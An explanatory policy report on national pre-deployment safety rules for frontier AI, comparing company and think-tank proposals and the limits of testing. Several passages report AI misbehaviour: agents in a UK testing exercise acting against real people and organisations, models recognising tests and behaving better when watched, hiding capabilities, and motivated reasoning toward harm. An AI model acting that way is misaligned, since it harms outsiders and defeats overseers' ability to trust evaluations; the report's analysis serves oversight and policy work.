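# National safety requirements before the deployment of frontier AI: acting alone and converging later

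## What counts as a national safety requirement before deployment?

A national safety requirement before deployment is a country's binding rule that the developer of a highly capable AI model must do something about the model's dangers before making it available for use. The duty may be light, such as publishing a document, or heavy, such as waiting for a government's permission. Medicines and aircraft have long been subject to heavy requirements. For AI, the idea is only a few years old, and most requirements legislatures have adopted so far are relatively light.

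These requirements address severe dangers to the public: help with building biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that act outside their developer's control. Other branches of AI law cover biased hiring software and faulty credit scores.

### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of their time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for models that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as a chatbot that writes software and answers chemistry questions. An influential earlier definition, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), covers highly capable models that *could* have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. The word "could" is deliberate, because a rule that applies before release has to cover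 models whose dangers nobody has yet confirmed. This definition also excludes narrow systems, such as a program for designing toxic molecules, on the ground that other laws can more easily reach someone who builds such a system on purpose.

Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their wording was too loose for a statute. Legislators have mostly turned to a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The clearest example comes from California, which is a state rather than a country but is home to several of the largest developers. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), including later fine-tuning. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT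 for AI*, puts the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about a fifth of that.

Legislators care about capability and use computation as a stand-in for it. Belfield defends this as practical because governments often learn what a model can do only after training or even after release, whereas a developer knows beforehand roughly how much computation it will use. But computation becomes a less reliable measure over time because, as Anderljung and colleagues pointed out, better data and algorithms can produce a leading model with less of it. California requires a yearly review to address this, with the first due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology must consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether anyone other than the developer can check.

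### Deployment

Deploying a model means making it available for use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) separates external deployment, to the public or to private customers, from internal deployment, where only the developer uses the model. In external deployment, how users access the model determines what the developer can still do once something goes wrong.

Most public releases give access through a chatbot or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The model stays on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can monitor how people use it, tighten the safeguards or switch it off. A limited preview works the same way but is open only to a chosen group of users. The American company Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model this way in April 2026. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules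 by the Washington think tank CSIS, the model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help.

Releasing a model's weights differs from offering hosted access because anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model on their own hardware. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that such a release cannot be revoked. The two kinds of access can also come at different times. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) records that the Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. OpenAI released the largest weights for GPT-2, an early model, 264 days after announcing it. A requirement therefore has to specify which event it precedes.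 One that applied only to the start of hosted access would not have covered the release of K3's weights.

Internal use is the hardest case to classify. Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, not counting access given mainly for evaluation. A developer's own use is therefore not deployment, but large developers must still send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) think the usual definition of internal deployment, a model available exclusively inside the company, is too narrow. A model on public sale may also be writing training data or testing its own successor, and they would define internal deployment by privileged tasks like these.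 The risks they list, including theft, sabotage of research and misuse by insiders, can arise before release. Anthropic's staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of its development, when a rule triggered only by external release would not yet have applied.

### What an evaluator does

In a pre-deployment evaluation, testers first try to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities and then test its safeguards. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the methods AISI uses to find dangerous capabilities: automated question sets, tasks in which the model must break into a mock computer system, long sessions with human experts, and trials of whether people do better at a task with the model than with an internet search. A poor result may only reflect inadequate testing, so testers reword their prompts, give the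 model extra training and software tools, and sometimes bypass its safeguards to see what it can do without them. They test the safeguards by attacking them as a malicious user would. Automated checks take one or two weeks, including the write-up, and full expert work can take several weeks more. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI had studied more than 30 systems and had found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it tested.

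### A ladder of rules

Pre-deployment requirements differ mainly in who looks at the model and what happens if they dislike what they find. From weakest to strongest:

1. **Publish a safety framework.** The developer writes down which capabilities would pose severe risk, how it will test for them and what it will do if they appear. Twelve companies had published such documents by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an American evaluation nonprofit. SB 53 made publication compulsory for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.
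2. **Test and report.** The developer assesses each new model and discloses the outcome. SB 53 contains this duty as well: no later than the moment of deployment, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, which the Act defines by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.
3. **Submit to an outside tester who cannot block.** An independent evaluator examines the model or the developer's practices, and the company still decides whether to release. Illinois has come closest to this among the US states. Its S.B. 315 makes third-party evaluation compulsory, according to CSIS, where California and New York ask developers only to disclose whether they used it.
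4. **Submit to a tester whose finding lets the government block.** Belfield sketches such a "release gate". Independent bodies, among them government institutes, test the model, and a regulator that finds the results unsatisfactory can demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before release.
5. **Obtain a licence.** Nobody may release a covered model without prior permission. Medicines are the familiar case: a company may sell a new drug only after it has gone through proper testing and the regulator has approved it.

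The fourth rung is the first to include power to block, the legal authority to stop, delay or reverse a release. Below it, a developer can in principle meet every reporting duty and still release a model that worries its testers. The lower rungs still have some force. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it has published and forbids materially false statements about it. The state can therefore enforce a company's written promise to hold back a dangerous model, though the company decides what to promise.

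The fourth and fifth rungs differ in who has to act. A government with a blocking power needs a reason to use it, and the model is released if the government does nothing, whereas a licensing requirement prevents release until the government approves it. Licensing can also cover development. Anderljung and colleagues cite experimental aircraft, which need special certification in the United States even for test flights, and suggest that a licence to develop the riskiest models might one day complement a licence to deploy them.

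Voluntary testing can look like the third rung from outside. Five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) have agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart, evaluate models before public release. These agreements are not requirements, because a company that declined to sign, or later withdrew, would break no law by releasing an untested model.

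### Acting alone, and on whom

A requirement is unilateral when one country, or the EU acting as a single market, adopts it without a matching commitment from others. Such a requirement can bind a developer only if the country or the EU has power over that developer, which it can get in two ways.

One basis for national regulation is territory. Belfield frames domestic regulation around models trained within a country's borders and companies headquartered there. Territorial authority also covers things that are never sold, including internal use, the security of the weights and the training run itself. It also lets a government limit what a company offers abroad, as the US did on 12 June 2026 with an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and its sister model Fable.

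The other hold is access to the market. A company based elsewhere must meet the rules if it wants to sell to the country's residents, and Anderljung and colleagues count denial of market access among the penalties for serious breaches. The EU has few frontier developers of its own, so it depends mostly on this hold. It is weaker than the first because a developer can stay out of the market and release the model everywhere else with its dangers unchanged. It is weaker still against published weights, which people can download from abroad without a sale that the country could forbid. A small country with no frontier developer can pass any of the five kinds of rule, but its leverage is limited to the sales it can block.

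### Convergence, harmonisation and mutual recognition

If several countries act alone, their rules will differ, but the differences might shrink or matter less through convergence, harmonisation or mutual recognition. Convergence means that rules grow alike without negotiation. For example, two neighbouring countries might each come to require an eye test, a theory paper and half an hour on the road for new drivers, because both face the same accidents and each copies what works next door. Harmonisation means that the two governments agree to adopt one common test. Mutual recognition means that each country keeps its own test but lets people drive on the other's licence. This is possible even if the tests are quite different, as long as each government trusts the other's examiners.

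Frontier AI safety frameworks have already partly converged. CSIS compared nine American, European and industry frameworks and found four elements in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk reduction. They differ on which models and harms to cover. Rules can converge through the Brussels effect, in which a large market's rules spread abroad because companies or governments find it easier to follow them everywhere. Harmonisation would take deliberate work, and Belfield proposes an international agency for it, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

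### History to 2024

Requiring a licence or approval before deployment is the strongest kind of requirement, and it was among the first that people asked for. In 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI publicly advocated licences for powerful models. So did Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, and the subject came up at a US Senate hearing on 16 May. A poll in January 2022, before ChatGPT, found that 52 percent of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, much as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

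*Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July 2023, with authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft alongside academics and think-tank researchers. Anderljung and colleagues based the case for rules before release on three problems. Dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly, and testers may miss them. Safeguards on a deployed model are hard to make reliable. Capabilities also spread fast, through open release, imitation or theft. In early 2023, users posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on public websites within a week of Meta sharing them with approved researchers. The paper considered three remedies of increasing strength: voluntary certification, a supervisory authority with power to fine, and licensing. It was more cautious about licensing than the public mood that spring, arguing that licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities and that imposing it on the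 models of the day might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. It also warned that hasty rules could lock in poor tests and entrench the largest firms.

Governments first chose testing and voluntary promises. In November 2023, Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where participating countries declared that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI and commissioned the international scientific report that Yoshua Bengio chairs. Britain's AI Safety Institute began evaluating models that month, and its staff counted 16 evaluated in the first year. The United States also set up an institute, and the two agreed to test jointly. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one is called CAISI. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and 27 countries and the EU acknowledged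 that governments have a role in deciding which capabilities are intolerable. By September, an international network included ten national institutes and the EU's AI Office, according to Belfield.

In California, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required frontier developers to adopt a safety protocol before training began, to build in a way to shut a model down, and to assess risks and put reasonable safeguards in place before release, according to a later analysis for the California State Assembly. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the state's Attorney General would have had a right to the unredacted report. Industry strongly opposed the bill, especially the shutdown provision. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and convened a working group of experts to reconsider the approach. A year later he signed SB 53, also written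 by Wiener, which kept the safety framework but left out the shutdown provision and the compulsory auditor.

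## What do the main proposals ask governments to require?

Three leading American developers published designs for frontier AI rules in the summer of 2026. In June Anthropic (2026) released its Advanced AI Framework, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should regulate powerful models much as they regulate airliners. OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a US federal law, the same month. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposed a standards body that the industry would largely pay for.

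All three companies want outsiders to test the most capable models, but they disagree about what should happen when a model does badly. Two proposals from outside the companies are stricter on that point. Belfield's scheme ties regulation to training computation, and the other would require developers to pass an independent audit before release.

| Design | Who is covered | Main risks | Who tests | Length of review | Who can stop a release |
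|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, and with either over $500 million a year in AI revenue or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research that worsens these | The developer, then an independent evaluator | Not fixed | A government agency, possibly only through a court |
| OpenAI | The "most capable" models; no figure | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; misalignment; self-improving AI | CAISI | A legal deadline; no figure | Only the developer |
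| Hassabis | Models above set benchmark scores | Cyber, biological and other severe threats; deception | An industry-funded standards body, with federal agencies | Up to 30 days | Only the developer at first; later, a failed test bars the model from the US market |
| Belfield | Training runs above 10^26 FLOP | Weapons and cyber capabilities, societal impacts, security, loss of control | Government institutes and other third parties | Not fixed | A regulator |
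| Independent audit | Possibly developers spending over $10 billion a year on AI research | Those named in a government standard | An independent auditor | Until the audit is complete | A regulator |

### Who the rules would cover

Anthropic's proposed rules would apply only to developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A university that trained such a model on a public supercomputer would be exempt because it would not meet the financial condition. A start-up with almost no sales but an annual AI research budget of $1.2 billion would fall under the rules once its models crossed the compute threshold.

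The compute threshold is low. Belfield estimates that even GPT-4 exceeded it, so the financial condition mainly determines which companies the rule covers. The blogger thezvi reads the rule the same way in *AI #173*, treating cost as the real threshold and the FLOP figure as a check that the company trains models at all. But thezvi expects the figure to alarm people who overlook that a company must meet both conditions, and would either raise it to 10^26 or drop it.

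Belfield uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with no financial condition, and expects it to rise so that it always covers only a few companies. The threshold matters most before training, when a developer planning a larger run would have to notify the government. A smaller run would need no notice, but Belfield's diagram still shows the resulting model being tested before release. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread over many scattered computers, would weaken the approach. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

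Hassabis would use capabilities to decide which models the rules cover. The standards body would choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and any model that scored high enough would count as "Frontier-class", wherever it came from and whether or not its developer published the weights. The body's choice of benchmarks would therefore determine which developers had to comply. This approach would catch a dangerous model trained with too little compute to reach a compute threshold, but only after the developer had trained it.

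OpenAI gives no figure. It asks for a narrow rule and clear thresholds for when an updated version needs a new test. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Fatima Faisal Khan, 2026), a provision-by-provision commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that shares the blueprint's title, found this a serious gap. OpenAI promises not to burden start-ups, but a start-up would face the expense of audits and tests on becoming a frontier developer. Khan argued that until somebody writes down the threshold and decides who pays, nobody can know whether the rule protects newcomers or entrenches the largest firms.

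An audit regime could initially use spending alone to decide which companies to audit. A threshold of about $10 billion a year in AI research would cover perhaps ten or twelve companies, including Chinese ones. It would miss a smaller company that copied a leading model's abilities at low cost, so the rule would need a way to add developers whose models turned out to be dangerous.

### What the tests cover and who runs them

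All the companies' proposals cover biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic adds loss of control, and automated research that could speed up or amplify the other dangers. OpenAI's longer list includes misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI accelerates the development of better AI. Hassabis would also test whether a model tries to deceive people or get around its safeguards.

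thezvi thinks Anthropic's four categories are good but wants a catch-all as well, because the next danger may fall outside them. Khan points out that loss of control and recursive self-improvement have no accepted measure, so a duty to monitor them cannot bind anyone until researchers develop one. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the measures with the companies, but Khan worries that a neutral law based on benchmarks shaped by industry would amount to an industry regime.

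Under Anthropic's framework, the developer tests its own models first. It publishes a "system card", a summary of tests and results, with the general release of any model that is materially more capable or less well protected than its earlier ones. Every six months it also publishes a report on the risks of its models as a whole. At least one independent evaluator reads the unredacted versions, gets access to the most capable models, questions the company and publishes a review. The evaluator can publicly disagree with the developer's estimate of the risk.

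Anthropic's framework would require developers only to engage an evaluator "regularly". It doesn't require them to wait for the evaluator's verdict before releasing each new model. In his essay, Amodei goes further. He argues that models above a compute threshold should undergo mandatory testing by a qualified third party, and that governments should block or reverse the release of those that fall short.

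OpenAI proposes three kinds of review. A private auditor would check each year whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. CAISI would run compulsory tests of the most capable models before public release, but only once it had enough expertise and capacity. Private assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine matters that a test of a single release can miss, such as security and progress towards self-improving AI.

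OpenAI also wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could cancel the state rules in a day, while the tests and assessors meant to replace them might take years to build, leaving a period with neither. OpenAI's proposal makes the replacement depend on a comprehensive federal framework being in place, which prevents this gap only if "in place" means operating. Anthropic would keep the state laws unless the federal regime were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its own proposal.

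### Regulatory markets

In a regulatory market, private regulators compete for work under government supervision. The government sets the safety standard and licenses several private organisations to check whether models meet it. Each developer must use one of these organisations. Officials inspect the private regulators and can withdraw the licence of any that does poor work. Amodei offers this as an alternative to a single government agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States.

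Private regulators can offer more expertise because they can pay technical staff more than a government usually can, and competition gives them a reason to improve their methods. But they would be judging their own customers, and a lenient regulator may attract more of them. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping". It suggests that the government rate evaluators on the rigour of their public reasoning and, in high-stakes cases, assign good ones to developers at random. A common industry fund could also pay the evaluators. These remedies would help, but they work by removing part of the market, since a developer that cannot choose its evaluator cannot reward one for being lenient or for being fast.

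Khan doubts that frontier AI needs private assessors. The US government relies on them to check the security of cloud computing services because there are too many services for officials to assess, but the United States has only about five frontier developers. Khan argues that government testers could start sooner, would be independent of the companies, and would have better access to the classified information that some tests need. If the number of model versions grew, a mix of public and private testers might be reasonable.

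*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), similarly proposes that the government do the checking at first, because no mature private market for it exists. The government would gradually hand the work over to approved private bodies but keep the power to step in. Anthropic instead proposes starting with independent evaluators and allowing a government tester to supplement or replace them later. ARI's order looks safer for a country with a capable public institute, such as Britain's AISI, which already does this kind of testing, because it does not depend on a market that has yet to form. A country without such an institute would have to build one or rely on another country's.

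Hassabis proposes a single standards body, unlike a regulatory market, which would have several. It would be based on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street and is overseen by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Hassabis wants its board to include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI. Companies would help write the early tests. The body would later write its own tests and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

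On September 15, OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they now planned to go ahead without it and hoped to launch by early 2027. Without federal oversight, the body would lack the part of the FINRA model that gives its rules public force. Participation would be voluntary, as it is with CAISI's testing agreements.

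### Day 25 of a 30-day review

Suppose a developer gives a new model to a tester 30 days before its planned public release. On day 25, the tester finds that the model, with its safeguards on, gives real help towards a biological weapon. Only Hassabis mentions 30 days, as the most notice a developer would give, but applying the same timetable to every proposal shows how they differ.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would report the finding and recommend stronger safeguards, but it could not forbid the release. The developer would have to publish the finding and explain its response, and it might face lawsuits if the model later contributed to severe harm. OpenAI would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised evaluation, but as worded, the ban would not apply to this model because it has undergone one.

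Khan called such an arrangement a "well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Khan thought the combination of publicity and liability workable for most risks. It is much weaker against a biological attack, because a lawsuit cannot undo the attack. OpenAI justifies the design by arguing that testing should draw on many sources of expertise instead of a "single institutional gatekeeper". Khan accepted that avoiding a government censor has real value, but noted that it also removes the only means of blocking a deployment outright.

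Under Hassabis's plan, the standards body could do little more than warn the developer during the voluntary phase. Once the tests became compulsory, a model would have to pass them to enter the US market, so the model in the example would stay out until the developer fixed it. The developer could still release it in countries without a similar rule. Hassabis would make the tests compulsory once the protocol had proved effective and robust, but he does not say who would decide that it had.

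Anthropic's framework gives the government more to work with, though less than summaries of it suggest. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described Amodei's position as a federal agency that could block a release from the first day. The framework itself presents powers to block as "possible approaches", and Anthropic would let governments begin with something lighter. In the fullest version, an agency could act in any of four situations:

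- The developer has not completed or published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards working.

The day-25 finding looks like the last of these. The agency could seek a fine, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. A government worried about abuse of these powers could make the agency go to court for each remedy. In an emergency the agency could act at once, but the measure would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Officials could not act just because they disliked a model or had their own theory of its dangers.

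The last situation concerns models "as deployed", and this model is still five days from release. Read strictly, this would make the agency wait until the model was out, although Amodei plainly wants governments to be able to stop it beforehand. A legislature borrowing the text would need to settle this, especially for models whose weights the developer plans to publish, since an order to restrict access would come too late once the weights were public. thezvi raises a separate doubt about the emergency exception. The US government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw a model at 90 minutes' notice when, in thezvi's view, no danger was imminent, and a loosely defined emergency power could permit the same thing again.

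Belfield's regulator would have the clearest authority, because it could block the release until the developer dealt with the problem. It might also have learned of the problem earlier, because Belfield's proposal would allow tests during training. In the independent-audit design, the developer submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. The auditor would reject this developer's safety case, and the model could not go on sale until the developer produced a better one.

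If the tester has found nothing by day 30 because its work is unfinished, OpenAI's proposal would let the developer release the model without penalty, even if the cause was a shortage of government staff or computers. Khan objected that this would make the rule weakest when the tester was most overloaded. A draft House bill implied funding for CAISI of roughly $100 million a year, and Khan expected the cost of scarce experts to be a bigger constraint than computing. Khan instead proposed a fixed-length extension, which would address OpenAI's concern about open-ended delay without treating an unfinished test as permission to release.

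Anthropic takes the opposite position. Giving an evaluator too little time would itself be a violation, and the agency could stop the developer from releasing further models until it had fixed the problem. The developer therefore has a strong reason to hand the model over early. Hassabis does not address missed deadlines, but an untested model would not have passed in the compulsory phase, which suggests that it would have to wait. Belfield sets no deadline, but a regulator would decide whether to authorise deployment, so the developer would presumably have to wait too. An audit regime would certainly make it wait. Under these stricter designs, a slow tester could hold up a harmless and useful model for months, which OpenAI wants to avoid, and none of them sets a limit on the delay.

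ARI claims that no current law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. This fairly describes OpenAI's blueprint, under which a company can publish a damning result and carry on. It fits less well with Anthropic's framework, which would let an agency act on the danger that remains after safeguards, or Hassabis's proposal, which requires a passing result in a later phase. But the binding part of each is either optional or promised for later, and neither sets a limit on acceptable risk. ARI wants a government authority to set that limit from the start.

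### Models that stay inside the company

Blocking the release on day 25 would not necessarily stop the developer's own staff from using the model. Anthropic's framework would make developers report on models they use internally if these are substantially riskier than the ones they sell, and its security rules cover the whole development process. One of thezvi's main objections, that the framework ignores internal development and deployment entirely, is therefore overstated. But the framework's penalties attach mainly to "deployment", which its list of definitions leaves out. A legislature that copied California's definition, under which a model is deployed only when a third party can use it, would create a duty to report dangerous internal use but no clear power to stop it.

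OpenAI would have its certified assessors examine internal deployments of highly capable systems and report their findings to CAISI. This proposal, too, includes no power to intervene. Belfield's requirements apply earliest, before training begins. A developer would have to notify the government of a large training run in advance and, eventually, submit a risk assessment or obtain approval before starting. Belfield compares this with the approval regulators require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Audits of large data centres would help to reveal secret runs, and a government could deny advanced chips to a company that refused to cooperate.

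Alex Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, thinks any scheme centred on release is misdirected. Amadori believes humanity will survive superintelligent AI only if governments worldwide restrict the development of powerful models, which no single country's law could achieve. Amodei accepts part of the argument, saying that the most powerful systems may at some point, perhaps soon, resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and need harsher controls. But Amodei would write rules for the dangers now emerging and build the capacity to tighten them, because rules written too far ahead may miss the real risks. The two disagree largely about timing. If a model could become uncontrollable during training, a test before release would come too late, however much power the tester had.

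## Can tests before release show that a model is safe enough?

Tests before release can show that a model is dangerous, but passing them is not enough to establish that it is safe. The proposals of Anthropic, OpenAI and the others all rely on tests to some degree, whether a government acts on the results or the company only publishes them. The value of these proposals therefore depends on how strongly a test that finds no danger indicates that the model is safe.

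### What a test can establish

A single success in a test proves that a model has a capability, such as breaking into a mock company network. Similarly, a single prompt that gets weapon instructions out of the model proves that a safeguard failed, and the developer can then repair it. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan described AISI's work as finding vulnerabilities and fixing them before a system is in wide use. Such repairs make a model safer even if the testers have missed other problems.

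A failed attempt proves much less than a successful one, because the tester may not have found the right way to draw the capability out. Tasks can also be too easy to show the limits of a model's abilities. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 before its release in June, it ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on its abilities. METR could not set the bound, because Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had tried before had failed. Based on the tests, trends across earlier models and a little information from Anthropic, METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It said it would need more time and information to be more confident. Also in June, METR tried and failed to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software unaided, according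 to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Testers need many runs to detect dangerous behaviour that appears only occasionally. On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI had run a hacking exercise 122 times across several models, with internet access on and some safety filters off. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI agent took action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to Mythos 5, which did the exercise 43 times. At that rate, a tester who ran the exercise five times on Mythos 5 would have had about a 30 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If a behaviour never appears in 300 runs, the tester can be 95 percent confident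 only that it occurs in fewer than about one run in 100. The exercise itself was also hazardous, and AISI no longer leaves internet access on as standard.

OpenAI has had some success in predicting how a model will behave after release. In June 2026 it described a method that simulates deployment beforehand, using about 1.3 million conversations. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and the method could not detect behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000. In a chatbot that handles 100 million messages a day, behaviour that rare would still occur 500 times a day. That may be tolerable if the behaviour is giving misleading answers, but probably not if it is helping with a pathogen.

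### Whether good behaviour will last

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in use as it does in tests. Researchers have found that recent models can often detect when they are being tested, and they may behave better when they do. If a new version does better in tests than the previous one, it may be safer, or it may only be better at recognising tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

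An OpenAI researcher goes further in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* and argues that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how models would act if humans were not constraining them. This seems too broad a claim for misuse. A tester can find out whether a model would help someone build a weapon by doing what that person would do, and the result is useful unless the model deliberately hides what it knows. The argument is much stronger for loss of control, where the danger is how the model itself acts when it believes nobody is watching.

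Even when testers notice a bad tendency, they may not foresee what it will lead to. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traced the AISI incident, and others like it, partly to its models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both flaws in earlier system cards.

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, share these doubts. In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November, they wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns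 AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). They were writing about safety techniques in general, and they said they were "highly uncertain" about whether AI would outrun human oversight. But they run one of the most experienced government testing programmes, and they did not claim that more testing would resolve their doubts.

### Safety cases

Because no single test is conclusive, a developer can combine test results with other evidence in a safety case, the structured argument that some proposals would require before release. An early example is *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a post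 on the forum LessWrong, called it the first thing like a safety case that a developer had made for a model.

The August 2026 *Risk Report* divides its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed. Others are that monitoring and security measures would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned. A reviewer can challenge each claim separately, and the overall case may survive if one fails. However, the claims are not fully independent, because a model that recognised tests could undermine the evidence about both its hidden abilities and its intentions.

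In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

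Their main reason for agreeing, that models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, will weaken as models improve. Regulators who rely on that reason need tests that can confirm the limit of a model's capabilities, but in June METR could not find an upper bound on the capabilities of Mythos 5.

METR had similar reservations about Anthropic's case on a second danger, AI that automates research, including AI research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered the February report, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, accepted that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning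 threshold.

The effect of such reviews would depend on who bears the burden of proof. If a government could block a model only when a tester found serious danger, the October review would not have justified a block, because METR thought the risk was low. If the developer had to demonstrate safety, the same review might have justified one, because METR found the demonstration inadequate. The stricter rule gives better protection against dangers that tests miss, but it would also hold back models that testers believe to be fairly safe.

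### Danger before and after the test

Even a perfect test would leave gaps if it took place only once, just before public release.

The first gap is internal use, which can begin well before release. On 15 July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was unreleased. The *Risk Report* calls it "Model 2" and rates it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic reviews models itself before deploying them internally, but the report argues that misalignment is more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. A test tied to public release would therefore come too late for internal use, the route Anthropic considers more dangerous. It would still come in time to address misuse by outsiders, who cannot use the model before its release unless they steal it.

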